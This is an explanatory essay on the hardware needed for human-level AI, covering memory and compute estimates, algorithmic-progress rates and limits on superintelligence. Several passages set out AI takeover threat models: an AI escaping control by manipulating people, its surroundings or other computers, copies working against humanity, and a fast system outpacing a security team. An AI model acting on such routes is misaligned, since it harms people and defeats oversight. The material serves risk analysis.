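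The threshold assumes the best possible software, so a missed principle or a bloated program would increase the hardware people need in practice without changing the threshold. But if he is wrong about memory, the threshold itself is higher.

Cannell thinks Byrnes is wrong about memory. Byrnes reports that Cannell estimates training a human-level system would take about 1,000 graphics chips, because of memory rather than arithmetic. In the comments, Cannell also explained why running one would take more than a single card. A network with 10¹⁴ synapses has to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can fetch only 10¹², so bandwidth alone would require 100 cards. Storing the network at one byte per synapse would require more than 4,000.

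He doesn't think compressing the brain's knowledge would help, because compressed knowledge usually takes more computation to use. For example, a program can store a three-dimensional scene in a small neural network, but it has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A large, well-organised table takes far more space but gives the answer in a few steps. He thinks the brain stores its knowledge more like the table.

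Cannell's objection predicts that a compact system should need much more arithmetic than the brain, and Byrnes tested this on GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and similar material, and the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that tenth performs about 3 × 10¹² FLOP in a thought of 0.3 seconds. Byrnes put the comparable work for GPT-3 at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which Cannell corrected to about 8 × 10¹¹. On either figure, GPT-3 does less arithmetic than that tenth of the cortex, and it is also more compact, with 175 billion weights against 10 trillion for a tenth of the brain's synapses. Cannell replied that the amounts of arithmetic are about equal within the uncertainty, but equal amounts would still count against his objection. The comparison is very rough, though, since it equates one step of a language model with one human thought.

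Cannell makes a better argument about how GPT-3 and the brain learn. GPT-3 learned from several hundred times as much text as a person ever encounters, and he thinks the brain's extra synapses let it learn from so little. If so, a small memory might be enough for a system that has finished learning but not for one that keeps learning. Byrnes himself considers continued learning essential for real AGI. He expects it to matter for less than 1% of the brain's signals, which would greatly reduce the bandwidth that learning needs. But the system would still need the spare memory, even if it rarely used it.

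An engineer who works on chips for running AI models reached a similar total by another route. He counted 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, which at one byte per connection is 68 terabytes. He concluded that this would take about 960 data-centre chips and cost perhaps $50 million with the rest of the equipment. Byrnes replied that existing programs for language, speech, images and movement each needed between 100 and 100,000 times less memory. The engineer agreed that a system probably wouldn't need the full amount, and suggested loading specialised networks only when a task needed them. He still doubted that it would all fit on an RTX 4090.

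Byrnes and Cannell disagree about whether an individual could run a human-level system or only a reasonably well-funded company could. Neither of their estimates would restrict it to a few giant sites, since even 1,000 data-centre chips would be less than a thousandth of Colossus 2.

### Estimates from scaling up the models of 2022

Many people at the time expected much higher requirements. In June 2022 the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, estimated that a system as productive as people in many kinds of remote work would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters (weights). The largest language models he discussed had about half a trillion. He called the estimate extremely rough and gave several reasons for it:

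- A model that gets each answer right 95% of the time will often go wrong in a conversation of more than 20 steps. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting through 20 steps without one is only 36%. Removing the last few errors usually takes a disproportionate increase in scale.
- A useful worker remembers last week and last year, whereas GPT-3 could take in only about three pages of text at once. In a standard transformer, computation and memory grow with the square of that length.
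- On BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, scores rose slowly as models grew. Mastering it seemed to require at least a tenfold increase in size.
- One rough estimate put the brain at 100 trillion parameters, though Barak saw no reason why an artificial network should need the same number.

Larger models also need more training data, so Barak assumed that the cost of training grows with the square of the model's size. He estimated that, at 2022 prices, training a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $50 billion, and training one with 100 trillion would cost $5 trillion. Running the smaller model at a person's pace would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, because it would have to generate intermediate reasoning as well as its answers, and often several attempts at each answer.

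At one byte per parameter, these models would fill 10 to 100 terabytes, or the memory of roughly 400 to 4,200 RTX 4090s. That matches the memory figure in Byrnes's list of doubts, but Barak deliberately assumed that people would only scale up the methods of 2022, and concluded that they would need better ones. His estimate is therefore evidence about the resources needed for one route to human-level AI, but little evidence about the smallest machine that could run it.

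The same difference may explain a forecast that Byrnes quotes from the prediction website Metaculus. In early 2023, the median estimate from 108 forecasters was that a system with human-level abilities would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, about 3,600 times the speed of his gaming card. Byrnes wondered whether the forecasters were assuming that algorithms would hardly improve. He also noted that Metaculus's bar was much lower than science at von Neumann's level, and that a huge version of an existing language model might pass it.

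### Chess and the insect brain

The threshold also depends on the task, and people are bad at guessing which tasks need a lot of computing. Christiano's example is chess, which people once took as a test of deep intelligence. He claims that superhuman chess takes less computing than an insect's brain does. Byrnes couldn't find the calculation behind this claim, so he tried to reconstruct it. A network that plays chess at a superhuman level probably has fewer than 50 million weights. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, which gives it at least twenty times as many adjustable connections as the network.

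The comparison is less one-sided for speed, because a chess network uses each weight many times to judge one position, and a program of this type usually examines many positions before it moves. A bee's brain also has to handle vision, flight and navigation at the same time. But the example shows that a task that seems to require a whole human mind can need only a tiny fraction of one.

Christiano suspects that science might be somewhat similar, though he thinks it clearly makes better use of the brain than chess does. Yudkowsky finds this hard to believe. In his conversation with Ngo, he argued that inventing a new technology requires people to drop old assumptions, find new ways to represent a problem, and work out which questions to ask. He doubted that a mind with a chimpanzee's general intelligence could do this just by specialising in science, at least if it were built with the usual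 training methods. Both think science might need surprisingly little hardware, but Christiano imagines a narrower mind running on it, while Yudkowsky imagines a fully general one with much better software.

### Testing the smallest machines

The 286 claim is specific enough to check with arithmetic. A small black-and-white video of 320 by 240 pixels, at 30 frames a second, sends the computer 2.3 million pixels a second. A 286 running at 12.5 megahertz has about five clock cycles for each pixel, but a single addition takes about seven, so the chip can't perform even one addition per pixel. A basic filter that combines each pixel with its neighbours would take more than a second per frame.

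That rules out processing every pixel of live video on this chip, no matter who writes the program, but it doesn't rule out vision. A program that looked at one pixel in sixteen would have about 87 cycles for each. Once it had found a ball or a face, it could follow that small area and ignore the rest, much as human eyes see sharply only in a small patch at the centre. A system also wouldn't need live video to do science, because it could read and write text.

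Memory is a more serious problem. Byrnes points out that even a superintelligence would be limited to the 286's 16 MB. At about a megabyte per book, that is 16 books of plain text, or around 50 with good compression, and the program has to fit in the same space. He suspects that this is too little knowledge for so complicated a world, and that the chip is too slow to make up for it by working things out as needed. The home computers of 1995 and the Cray-1 had no more memory than this, so the same objection applies to them.

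A large disk would weaken the objection but make the system much slower. Without one, Yudkowsky's claim requires that everything a capable scientist must have ready at any moment can be compressed into a few dozen books. That seems unlikely, but nobody has proved it false.

### Why a safe size is so hard to prove

Showing that a computer is too weak for a task means ruling out every program that could run on it, whereas one working program is enough to show that it is powerful enough. A machine with 64 kilobytes of memory can hold 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ different patterns of bits, a number with more than 157,000 digits, so nobody could check the programs one by one. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* notes that the well-known theorems limiting what can be proved about programs apply to machines with unlimited memory, so they don't rule out such a proof for a small computer. McCarthy mentions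 a related result, that there is no general method for proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, or even close to the shortest.

The practical alternative is to find something that every dangerous program must do and show that the machine can't do it. The essay tries this with the Commodore 64, reasoning that a program could escape human control by manipulating people, manipulating its surroundings, or taking over other computers. Manipulating people seems to require fluent language, and the machine can't store a normal vocabulary. Manipulating its surroundings seems to require simulating them. A simulation of 1,000 atoms, with nine numbers for each atom at the start and nine at the end, takes 72,000 bytes, more than the computer's 65,536.

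The essay's conclusion that a lone Commodore 64 is almost certainly safe is very plausible but not proven, because a few hundred words can manipulate a person and a program can plan without simulating atoms. Viruses have shown for decades that a program needs very little memory to take over other computers, so the conclusion depends on keeping the machine off any network. According to the essay, a disk drive under the program's control would act as extra memory, and enough connected Commodore 64s might run a dangerous system.

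For larger machines, the essay has to rely on experience. It considers the Cray-1 reasonably safe because people have had that much computing power for about half a century without creating AGI, and because evolution hasn't produced general intelligence in the fruit fly, whose 50 million or so synapses give it roughly comparable resources. This is decent evidence that nobody will build AGI on a Cray-1 by accident, but weak evidence about how small a computer could run a human-level system. McCarthy's claim was that people didn't know how to program such machines, and evolution didn't select fruit flies for the ability to do science.

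The essay cannot establish whether a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small hobby computer with 4 GB of memory and a speed of 13.5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, is safe or dangerous. It suggests harmless experiments that might help, such as finding the least hardware that can play chess or Go at expert level. These would show how far good software can reduce the requirements of a known task, but each result would only be another upper limit. Computers have no equivalent of the theory that engineers use to calculate how much uranium they can safely keep in one place, so anyone who declares a particular size of machine safe is relying on judgement.

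## How fast the hardware needed for a given ability falls

In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. About seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, a better model trained with a tenth as much computing. The newer model has 30 billion weights, so it needs less than half the memory. It uses only about 3 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), which cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 24. But an answer from it costs more, because it writes far more tokens per answer and each token costs about as much as before.

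Between these two models, the computing needed for training fell tenfold, the memory needed to run the model fell by a factor of 2.4, and the price of an answer went up. Most published rates of algorithmic progress (software improvement that lowers the computing needed for the same ability) are for training, but the claim that a gaming PC could run a human-level system depends on the hardware needed to run a model.

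### Training to a fixed ability

The early measurements concerned image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 programs in 2020 and found that the computing needed to train a program to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, or by half about every 16 months. Better software can seem to have contributed little or nearly everything, depending on the target score, because early programs can reach an easy score with a little more computing but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one.

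The computing needed to train a language model to a given performance is usually estimated to fall about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text and fitted a formula relating performance to computing and date. They found that the computing needed halved every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Anson Ho, the lead author, also led the estimate of how much further ordinary chips can improve.

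Ho has since become less confident in that result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he explains that the formula assumed every lab had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that growth could be up to nine times slower once this is corrected, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

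A newer estimate covers harder tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability, a method that Epoch AI now uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training computing F as follows:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with computing, and b is the quality of the software. Estimating k requires models that differ only in size, and the estimate used just 12, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. If k comes from a single generation of Llama, the central estimate of that yearly factor is 4, 5 or 20, depending on the generation. With statistical uncertainty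 included, the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher studied how soon after one model reaches a certain score somebody trains an equally good one with less computing. He used an index that averages ten tests. For each of a dozen score levels, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least training computing up to that point, and drew a line through them.

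The lines fall by between about twofold and 30,000-fold a year, and some are based on only two models. The median is 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels he trusts more is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. After considering other evidence, he expects about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

One commenter objected that the result depended on two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and found falls of 44-fold and 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew that claim. Other objections are harder to answer. Later developers may tune their models to the tests, test questions may leak into the training data, and many newer models do well partly because they compute for longer when answering. The same commenter still expected a steep fall. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached a score of about 65 in September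 2025 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough for the same score a year later, and the commenter guessed 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold drop.

Catching up may well be faster than advancing the frontier. A later developer knows that the ability is possible, may know roughly how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's output. The catch-up rate is more relevant than the frontier rate to the spread of dangerous abilities, but it is much less useful for predicting how soon a new ability will first appear.

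Ho's best guess for progress across all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He adds that his estimate might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all put progress at about three- or fourfold a year. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because one measures early training, another measures prices, and the third is a guess by the head of Anthropic.

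### Gains that appear only at large scale

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Two explanations are that training data improved a great deal, and that some improvements save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones.

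In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the second explanation. They trained small language models and removed recent improvements to measure how much extra computing would make up for each one. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. A modern transformer with all of them needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times less. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, brought the total reduction to 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold that the 2024 paper by Ho and his co-authors implies for 2012 to 2023.

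They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold gain came from the discovery that developers had been making large models too big and training them on too little text. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the discovery about model size, whose gains both depend on scale, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

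Gundlach and colleagues think software may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than hardware did. An RTX 4090 at full speed would finish a run that small in about two minutes, but would need about five years to reach the 2023 figure. On this evidence, someone who trains a model from scratch at home has gained much less from better algorithms than the big laboratories have.

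The 2023 figure, though, is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so small errors in the slope make a big difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still quotes 6,930-fold, twice the current total, from an earlier version of the same analysis.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that large training runs also gained most because developers cared about large runs. If laboratories had been stuck with small budgets, they might have looked for and found methods that work well on them. If so, the record of the past decade is weak evidence of how far software for small machines could improve if people tried.

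In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han (2026) combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a day and a half on an RTX 4090. At that scale, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the whole period, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The experiment left out synthetic data (text written by other models) and the later stages of training, from which many recent gains have come. This combined estimate is reasonable for early training at small scale but probably much too low for everything else.

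### Running a model and paying for it

Hans Gundlach also led the most careful study of prices, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). It multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price anyone charged at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7-fold a year on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate rests on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

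Epoch AI had earlier found much faster falls, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of ability. Those figures measure the price per token, so they don't account for newer models using more tokens.

A price can fall because of competition or cheaper chips as well as better software. To separate these, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies can sell access to the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, the price for these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware got about 30% cheaper each year, which leaves a 3.2-fold annual gain from software, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimated software gain disappears if one includes every open-weight model instead of only those with the best value. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which models one counts, though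 the result for all models is weaker evidence against a gain because many developers were not aiming for a low-cost score on this test.

This is the closest thing to a measured rate for running a model, but it doesn't measure the hardware required. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which store many weights but use only a small share of them for each token. This makes them cheap to run for a company that serves thousands of users from the same chips. A person at home still has to store every weight, and a gaming card has only 24 or 32 GB of fast memory.

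The memory needed for a given ability seems to have fallen more slowly than the training computing, at least in the few cases that are easy to compare. The two Qwen models imply that the number of weights fell about fourfold per year, against fortyfold for training computing. A comparison over five years gives a lower rate of about 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, has about 20 billion weights, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion, and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after the same amount of training computing. Shorter number formats also save memory, but only once. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the true rates for a fixed ability are probably higher, since the newer model in each pair is also the better one.

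Meanwhile, the best results have become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Much of the increase comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, but the extra work recurs with every answer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model set a record on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress among the best-value models coincided with higher spending per question.

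Extra tokens are a smaller obstacle for a single card than extra memory, because the user can wait longer for them. At 4 bits per weight, the 3 billion weights that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses for each token take up 1.5 GB, which an RTX 4090 can read about 670 times a second. At that speed, a task needing 10 million tokens would take a little over four hours. In practice it would take longer, and storing a long chain of reasoning also uses memory.

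Scher thinks the cost per task hardly matters for catastrophic misuse. He cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, too little to deter anyone. The commenter who had challenged his method replied that cost does matter for the hardest tasks now worth paying for. Both can be right, because a task that only the newest model can do this year, and at great expense, will probably be cheap fairly soon if the price trend continues.

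### How long until one card is enough

The most direct evidence about gaming PCs is Epoch AI's comparison of the best models that fit on one card with the best models anywhere. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs less than $2,500, could run open models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. These models had up to about 40 billion weights, which take up 20 GB at 4 bits each.

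If that lag still holds, the best model that runs on a gaming card in October 2026 can match the best models from some point between October 2025 and April 2026. Epoch AI finds that the leading score on its ECI scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the model on the card would score about 7 to 14 points below the leader.

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 ECI points. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. Many of these models are far too big for a gaming card, but anyone who has the weights can try to compress them or use them to train a smaller model, and the original developer cannot take the weights back.

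As measured by tests, the best small model has been less than a year of progress behind the best model overall. This doesn't mean that one card can do everything a whole data centre could do a year earlier. A single copy of a leading model has never needed anything like a whole data centre, and the leading laboratories also use their hardware to serve millions of people and run experiments.

### Distillation and flattering tests

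Part of the fall in the computing needed for training comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, a language model from 2018, with 40% fewer weights, and took 3% as much computing to train. Analysts usually leave out the computing used to train the larger model, so their statistics show distillation as a saving of thirty-fold or more.

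Ho points out that if nobody has ever used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, distillation can reproduce the best existing abilities with less compute, but it can't by itself produce better ones with the same 10²⁵. A high catch-up rate may therefore depend on other people continuing to build large models, which is why the 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out distilled models. Scher includes them because large models do exist and people do use them to train small ones. Including them is right for measuring how abilities spread, but the rate without distillation is a better guide to whether hardware limits will prevent a dangerous system from being built in the first place.

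Tests also make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than 6 to 12 months. Scher's data seems to include an example. The 1.2-billion-weight version of EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, scored above 25 on his index in July 2025, while the original GPT-4 scored 21.5. The small model is probably better at some of the things the index measures, such as school-style mathematics, but hardly anyone would expect it to replace GPT-4 in general use.

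A small model also can't store as much knowledge. At one byte per weight, the 1.2 billion weights take up 1.2 GB, and no training method can make them hold more than that. Patel and Han say small models benefit so much from carefully chosen text because their capacity is limited, whereas a large model has room for nearly everything. A small model can look facts up on a disk or online, which helps with things like dates and formulas. It's less clear that this helps with the background knowledge a scientist uses to decide what to look up. Most tests use short questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about this.

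### How long a 10,000-fold fall takes

Suppose the hardware a task requires falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement has fallen by gᵗ, so the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is

t = ln F ÷ ln g years.

The table applies this to a 10,000-fold fall, for instance from 10,000 gaming cards to one.

| Source of the rate | What falls | Fall per year | Time for a 10,000-fold fall |
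|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Early training, small scale | 1.57-fold | 20 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Early training, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 8.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running, software's share | 3.2-fold | 7.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, without distilled models | 6-fold | 5.1 years |
| Scher, median | Training, catching up | 16-fold | 3.3 years |
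| Scher, weighted average | Training, catching up | 60-fold | 2.2 years |

The uncertainty within each row matters as much as the differences between rows. Scher's own range of 2-fold to 200-fold a year gives times from 13 years down to 21 months. An error in the starting point matters less, because the formula uses only its logarithm. If the true gap were 100,000-fold, the time would rise by about two years at threefold a year and by about seven months at sixtyfold.

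The third row is the relevant one for running a system at home. If chips also keep getting 30% cheaper each year, the total rate is 4.6-fold a year, and a 10,000-fold fall in cost takes six years. But this rate comes from less than two years of prices, and the memory needed may fall more slowly than cost. The formula also assumes that improvement continues at the same pace, which it can't once the requirement reaches the hardware threshold, wherever that is.

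Byrnes's gaming-PC claim allows three years of improvement once people know how to build a human-level system. If hardware requirements fell 3.2-fold a year, they would fall 33-fold in that time. A system that first ran on 30 gaming cards could then run on one. A system that first needed 1,000 cards could run on one within three years only if its requirements fell tenfold a year. That is faster than the measured rate for running systems, but well within the range of estimates for training them.

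Present trends are therefore consistent with the gaming-PC claim but give it little support. They would support it if the first human-level system were a language model of roughly today's kind, since small models have so far matched such models on most tests within about a year. If the system needs tens of terabytes of memory, as Cannell expects, nothing measured so far shows that software could fit it into 24 GB.

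## How far above human level a machine of limited size could be

A computer of fixed size could still be far more capable than a person, in which case its hardware limits would not protect anyone. How far it could exceed human level depends on the kind of advantage, because each kind requires different hardware.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the forms suit different tasks, but Bostrom thought each could eventually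 build the others.

Speed and number are ordinary quantities, so anyone can estimate how much of each a given computer provides. Nobody has a comparable scale for quality, and according to the summary, it isn't obvious what multiplying it by ten would mean.

### Speed

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary chip's clock ticks 2 billion times, or ten million times as often. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster than that.

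Signal delay limits the size of anything that has to work as a single mind. A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds. In that time, light travels 375 kilometres through space, or about 250 through optical fibre. A machine as wide as a small country could therefore have the same internal delay as a brain.

A designer can use this advantage to make a machine larger or faster, but a faster machine has to be smaller. Suppose signal delays must be no longer, relative to the machine's speed of thought, than they are in a brain. A machine wired with optical fibre that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a brain can then be at most 250 metres wide. The limit is 25 metres at 10,000 times and 25 centimetres at a million times. A single mind that filled a large data-centre building could therefore run up to about 1,000 times as fast as a person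 before the speed of light became a problem, though the switches between chips would add further delays.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a higher figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors can switch at least ten million times as often as neurons fire. Even if replacing one spike took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an illustration of what physics allows. It covers only passing on a spike, not determining whether a neuron fires, though they doubt that this would need a much longer chain of steps.

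A machine that thinks at 10,000 times human speed has to do 10,000 times as much arithmetic per second as it would at human speed, and read its memory 10,000 times as often. Suppose thinking at human speed takes 100 passes a second through 100 GB of stored knowledge. The faster machine would then have to read 10¹⁷ bytes a second, which is the memory bandwidth of about 30,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has many more chips than that, but these 30,000 would have to exchange results every millionth of a second. Today's network equipment probably couldn't do that, although it would be easier if the program used only a little of its knowledge for each thought.

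Forecasts by people who expect such systems soon are more modest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI systems to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. A gaming card can already read the active weights of a small language model fast enough to produce about that many words a second, so the writing speed is plausible, though each word may not represent as much thought as a person's would.

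A system that thought 50 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in about a week. If a company's security team needed a day to respond to an intrusion, the system would have the equivalent of 50 days to plan its next moves.

### Number

Dividing Colossus 2's 946 megawatts among the brains it could match gives a rough check on the brain estimates.

| Speed needed to match a brain | Copies Colossus 2 could run at peak speed | Power for each copy | Compared with a 20-watt brain |
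|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 220 million | 4.3 watts | about a fifth |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.2 million | 430 watts | about 21 times |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 22,000 | 43 kilowatts | about 2,150 times |

The low estimate implies that present chips already use energy almost five times as efficiently as the brain does. That is possible, since a program need not imitate neurons, but it is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the 220 million figure. The middle and high estimates pass this check easily.

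These counts assume that chips run at peak speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips running models achieve between 5% and 30% of peak speed, which would reduce the middle estimate from 2.2 million copies to between 110,000 and 660,000.

Copies with identical weights can share one stored set, but copies that have each learned different things need more storage. If Colossus 2 has 80 GB of memory for each H100-equivalent, it could hold about 890,000 separate copies at 100 GB each. If each one needed 100 terabytes, as a synapse-by-synapse copy of a brain would, it could hold only 890. The largest counts therefore apply only to copies that know nearly the same things.

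Epoch AI made its own count in 2025, based on the work models do rather than on comparisons with the brain. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so by that measure the models' output matched the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, the same output matched the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models could already do.

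The hardware behind that estimate was about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that would be enough for only about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI says this is 500 times fewer than its own estimate, but the gap is about 60 times by its own figures, or about 20 times if the brains work around the clock and the workers only eight hours a day. GPT-5 apparently needed far less computing for the tasks it could do than a comparison with the brain would suggest, but it couldn't replace a person on other tasks however much computing it used.

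Reports from 2026 suggest that companies get much less work out of agents than such totals imply. The investor Tom Tunguz, drawing on figures that OpenAI published in September, describes one engineer supervising about three workdays of agent running time each day, after a 40-fold increase in spending on computing. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A data centre with enough chips to run a million AI workers may not have enough people to check their work.

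### Copies on the hardware that trained them

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, calculated how many copies of the first human-level system its makers could run. He assumed that training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, and that one copy would then need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to work at human speed. Since a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the computing used for training could instead provide

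10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸ copy-years.

That is about 300 million copies running for a year each, more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked for Google or Intel and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks that if they all worked against humanity, their numbers alone would make them a danger to civilization, even if none of them were cleverer than a person, and that they could earn money to rent more chips.

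Karnofsky's inputs came from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need. He assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, which makes his total number of copies ten times higher. The training run of 10³⁰ FLOP is also so large that Colossus 2 would need more than 14 years at full speed to perform it. If training took only 10²⁶ FLOP, the higher of Cannell's two figures, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies running for a year.

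At Byrnes's ratio of 20, based on how people learn, the computing used for training could run just 20 copies for a year. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions one explanation for the huge difference, which Byrnes only partly accepts. A brain with so many connections might be able to keep learning usefully for millions of years, but people die long before that, so there was no evolutionary pressure to use that capacity.

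A ratio of 20 wouldn't make a large population of copies any less likely. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. Colossus 2 could do that much arithmetic in about half a minute, though the learning would take longer if it had to happen in a fixed order. Once one system was trained, the cluster could run 22 million copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, however much compute the training had used. The ratio measures how many copies the compute from one training run would be enough to run, but the number anyone could run in practice depends on how many chips they can get.

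Other forecasts give similarly large numbers. *Counting AGIs* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after human-level AI arrives. *AI 2027* forecast a million copies running at 50 times human speed on 6% of one company's computing power. These forecasts are not fully independent, because they all depend on guesses about future chip supplies and how much computing each copy will need.

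Running more copies of an AI researcher also takes computing away from other uses. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that an AI company would use about 60% of its computing to serve customers, 30% to train its next model and 10% for experiments. If the AI researcher's ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, the company would do better to run no copies and use the chips for experiments. This is a sensible reason for a company trying to improve its AI to limit the number of copies, but it doesn't apply to someone with a stolen model and a different goal.

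### Quality

Bostrom wrote for Edge in 2009 that better designs and learning methods might matter even more than speed or memory, but were harder to predict. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out every step of any program, so in one sense these improvements add nothing new. But at one step per second, that person would need more than 60 million years to repeat what an H100 can do in one second.

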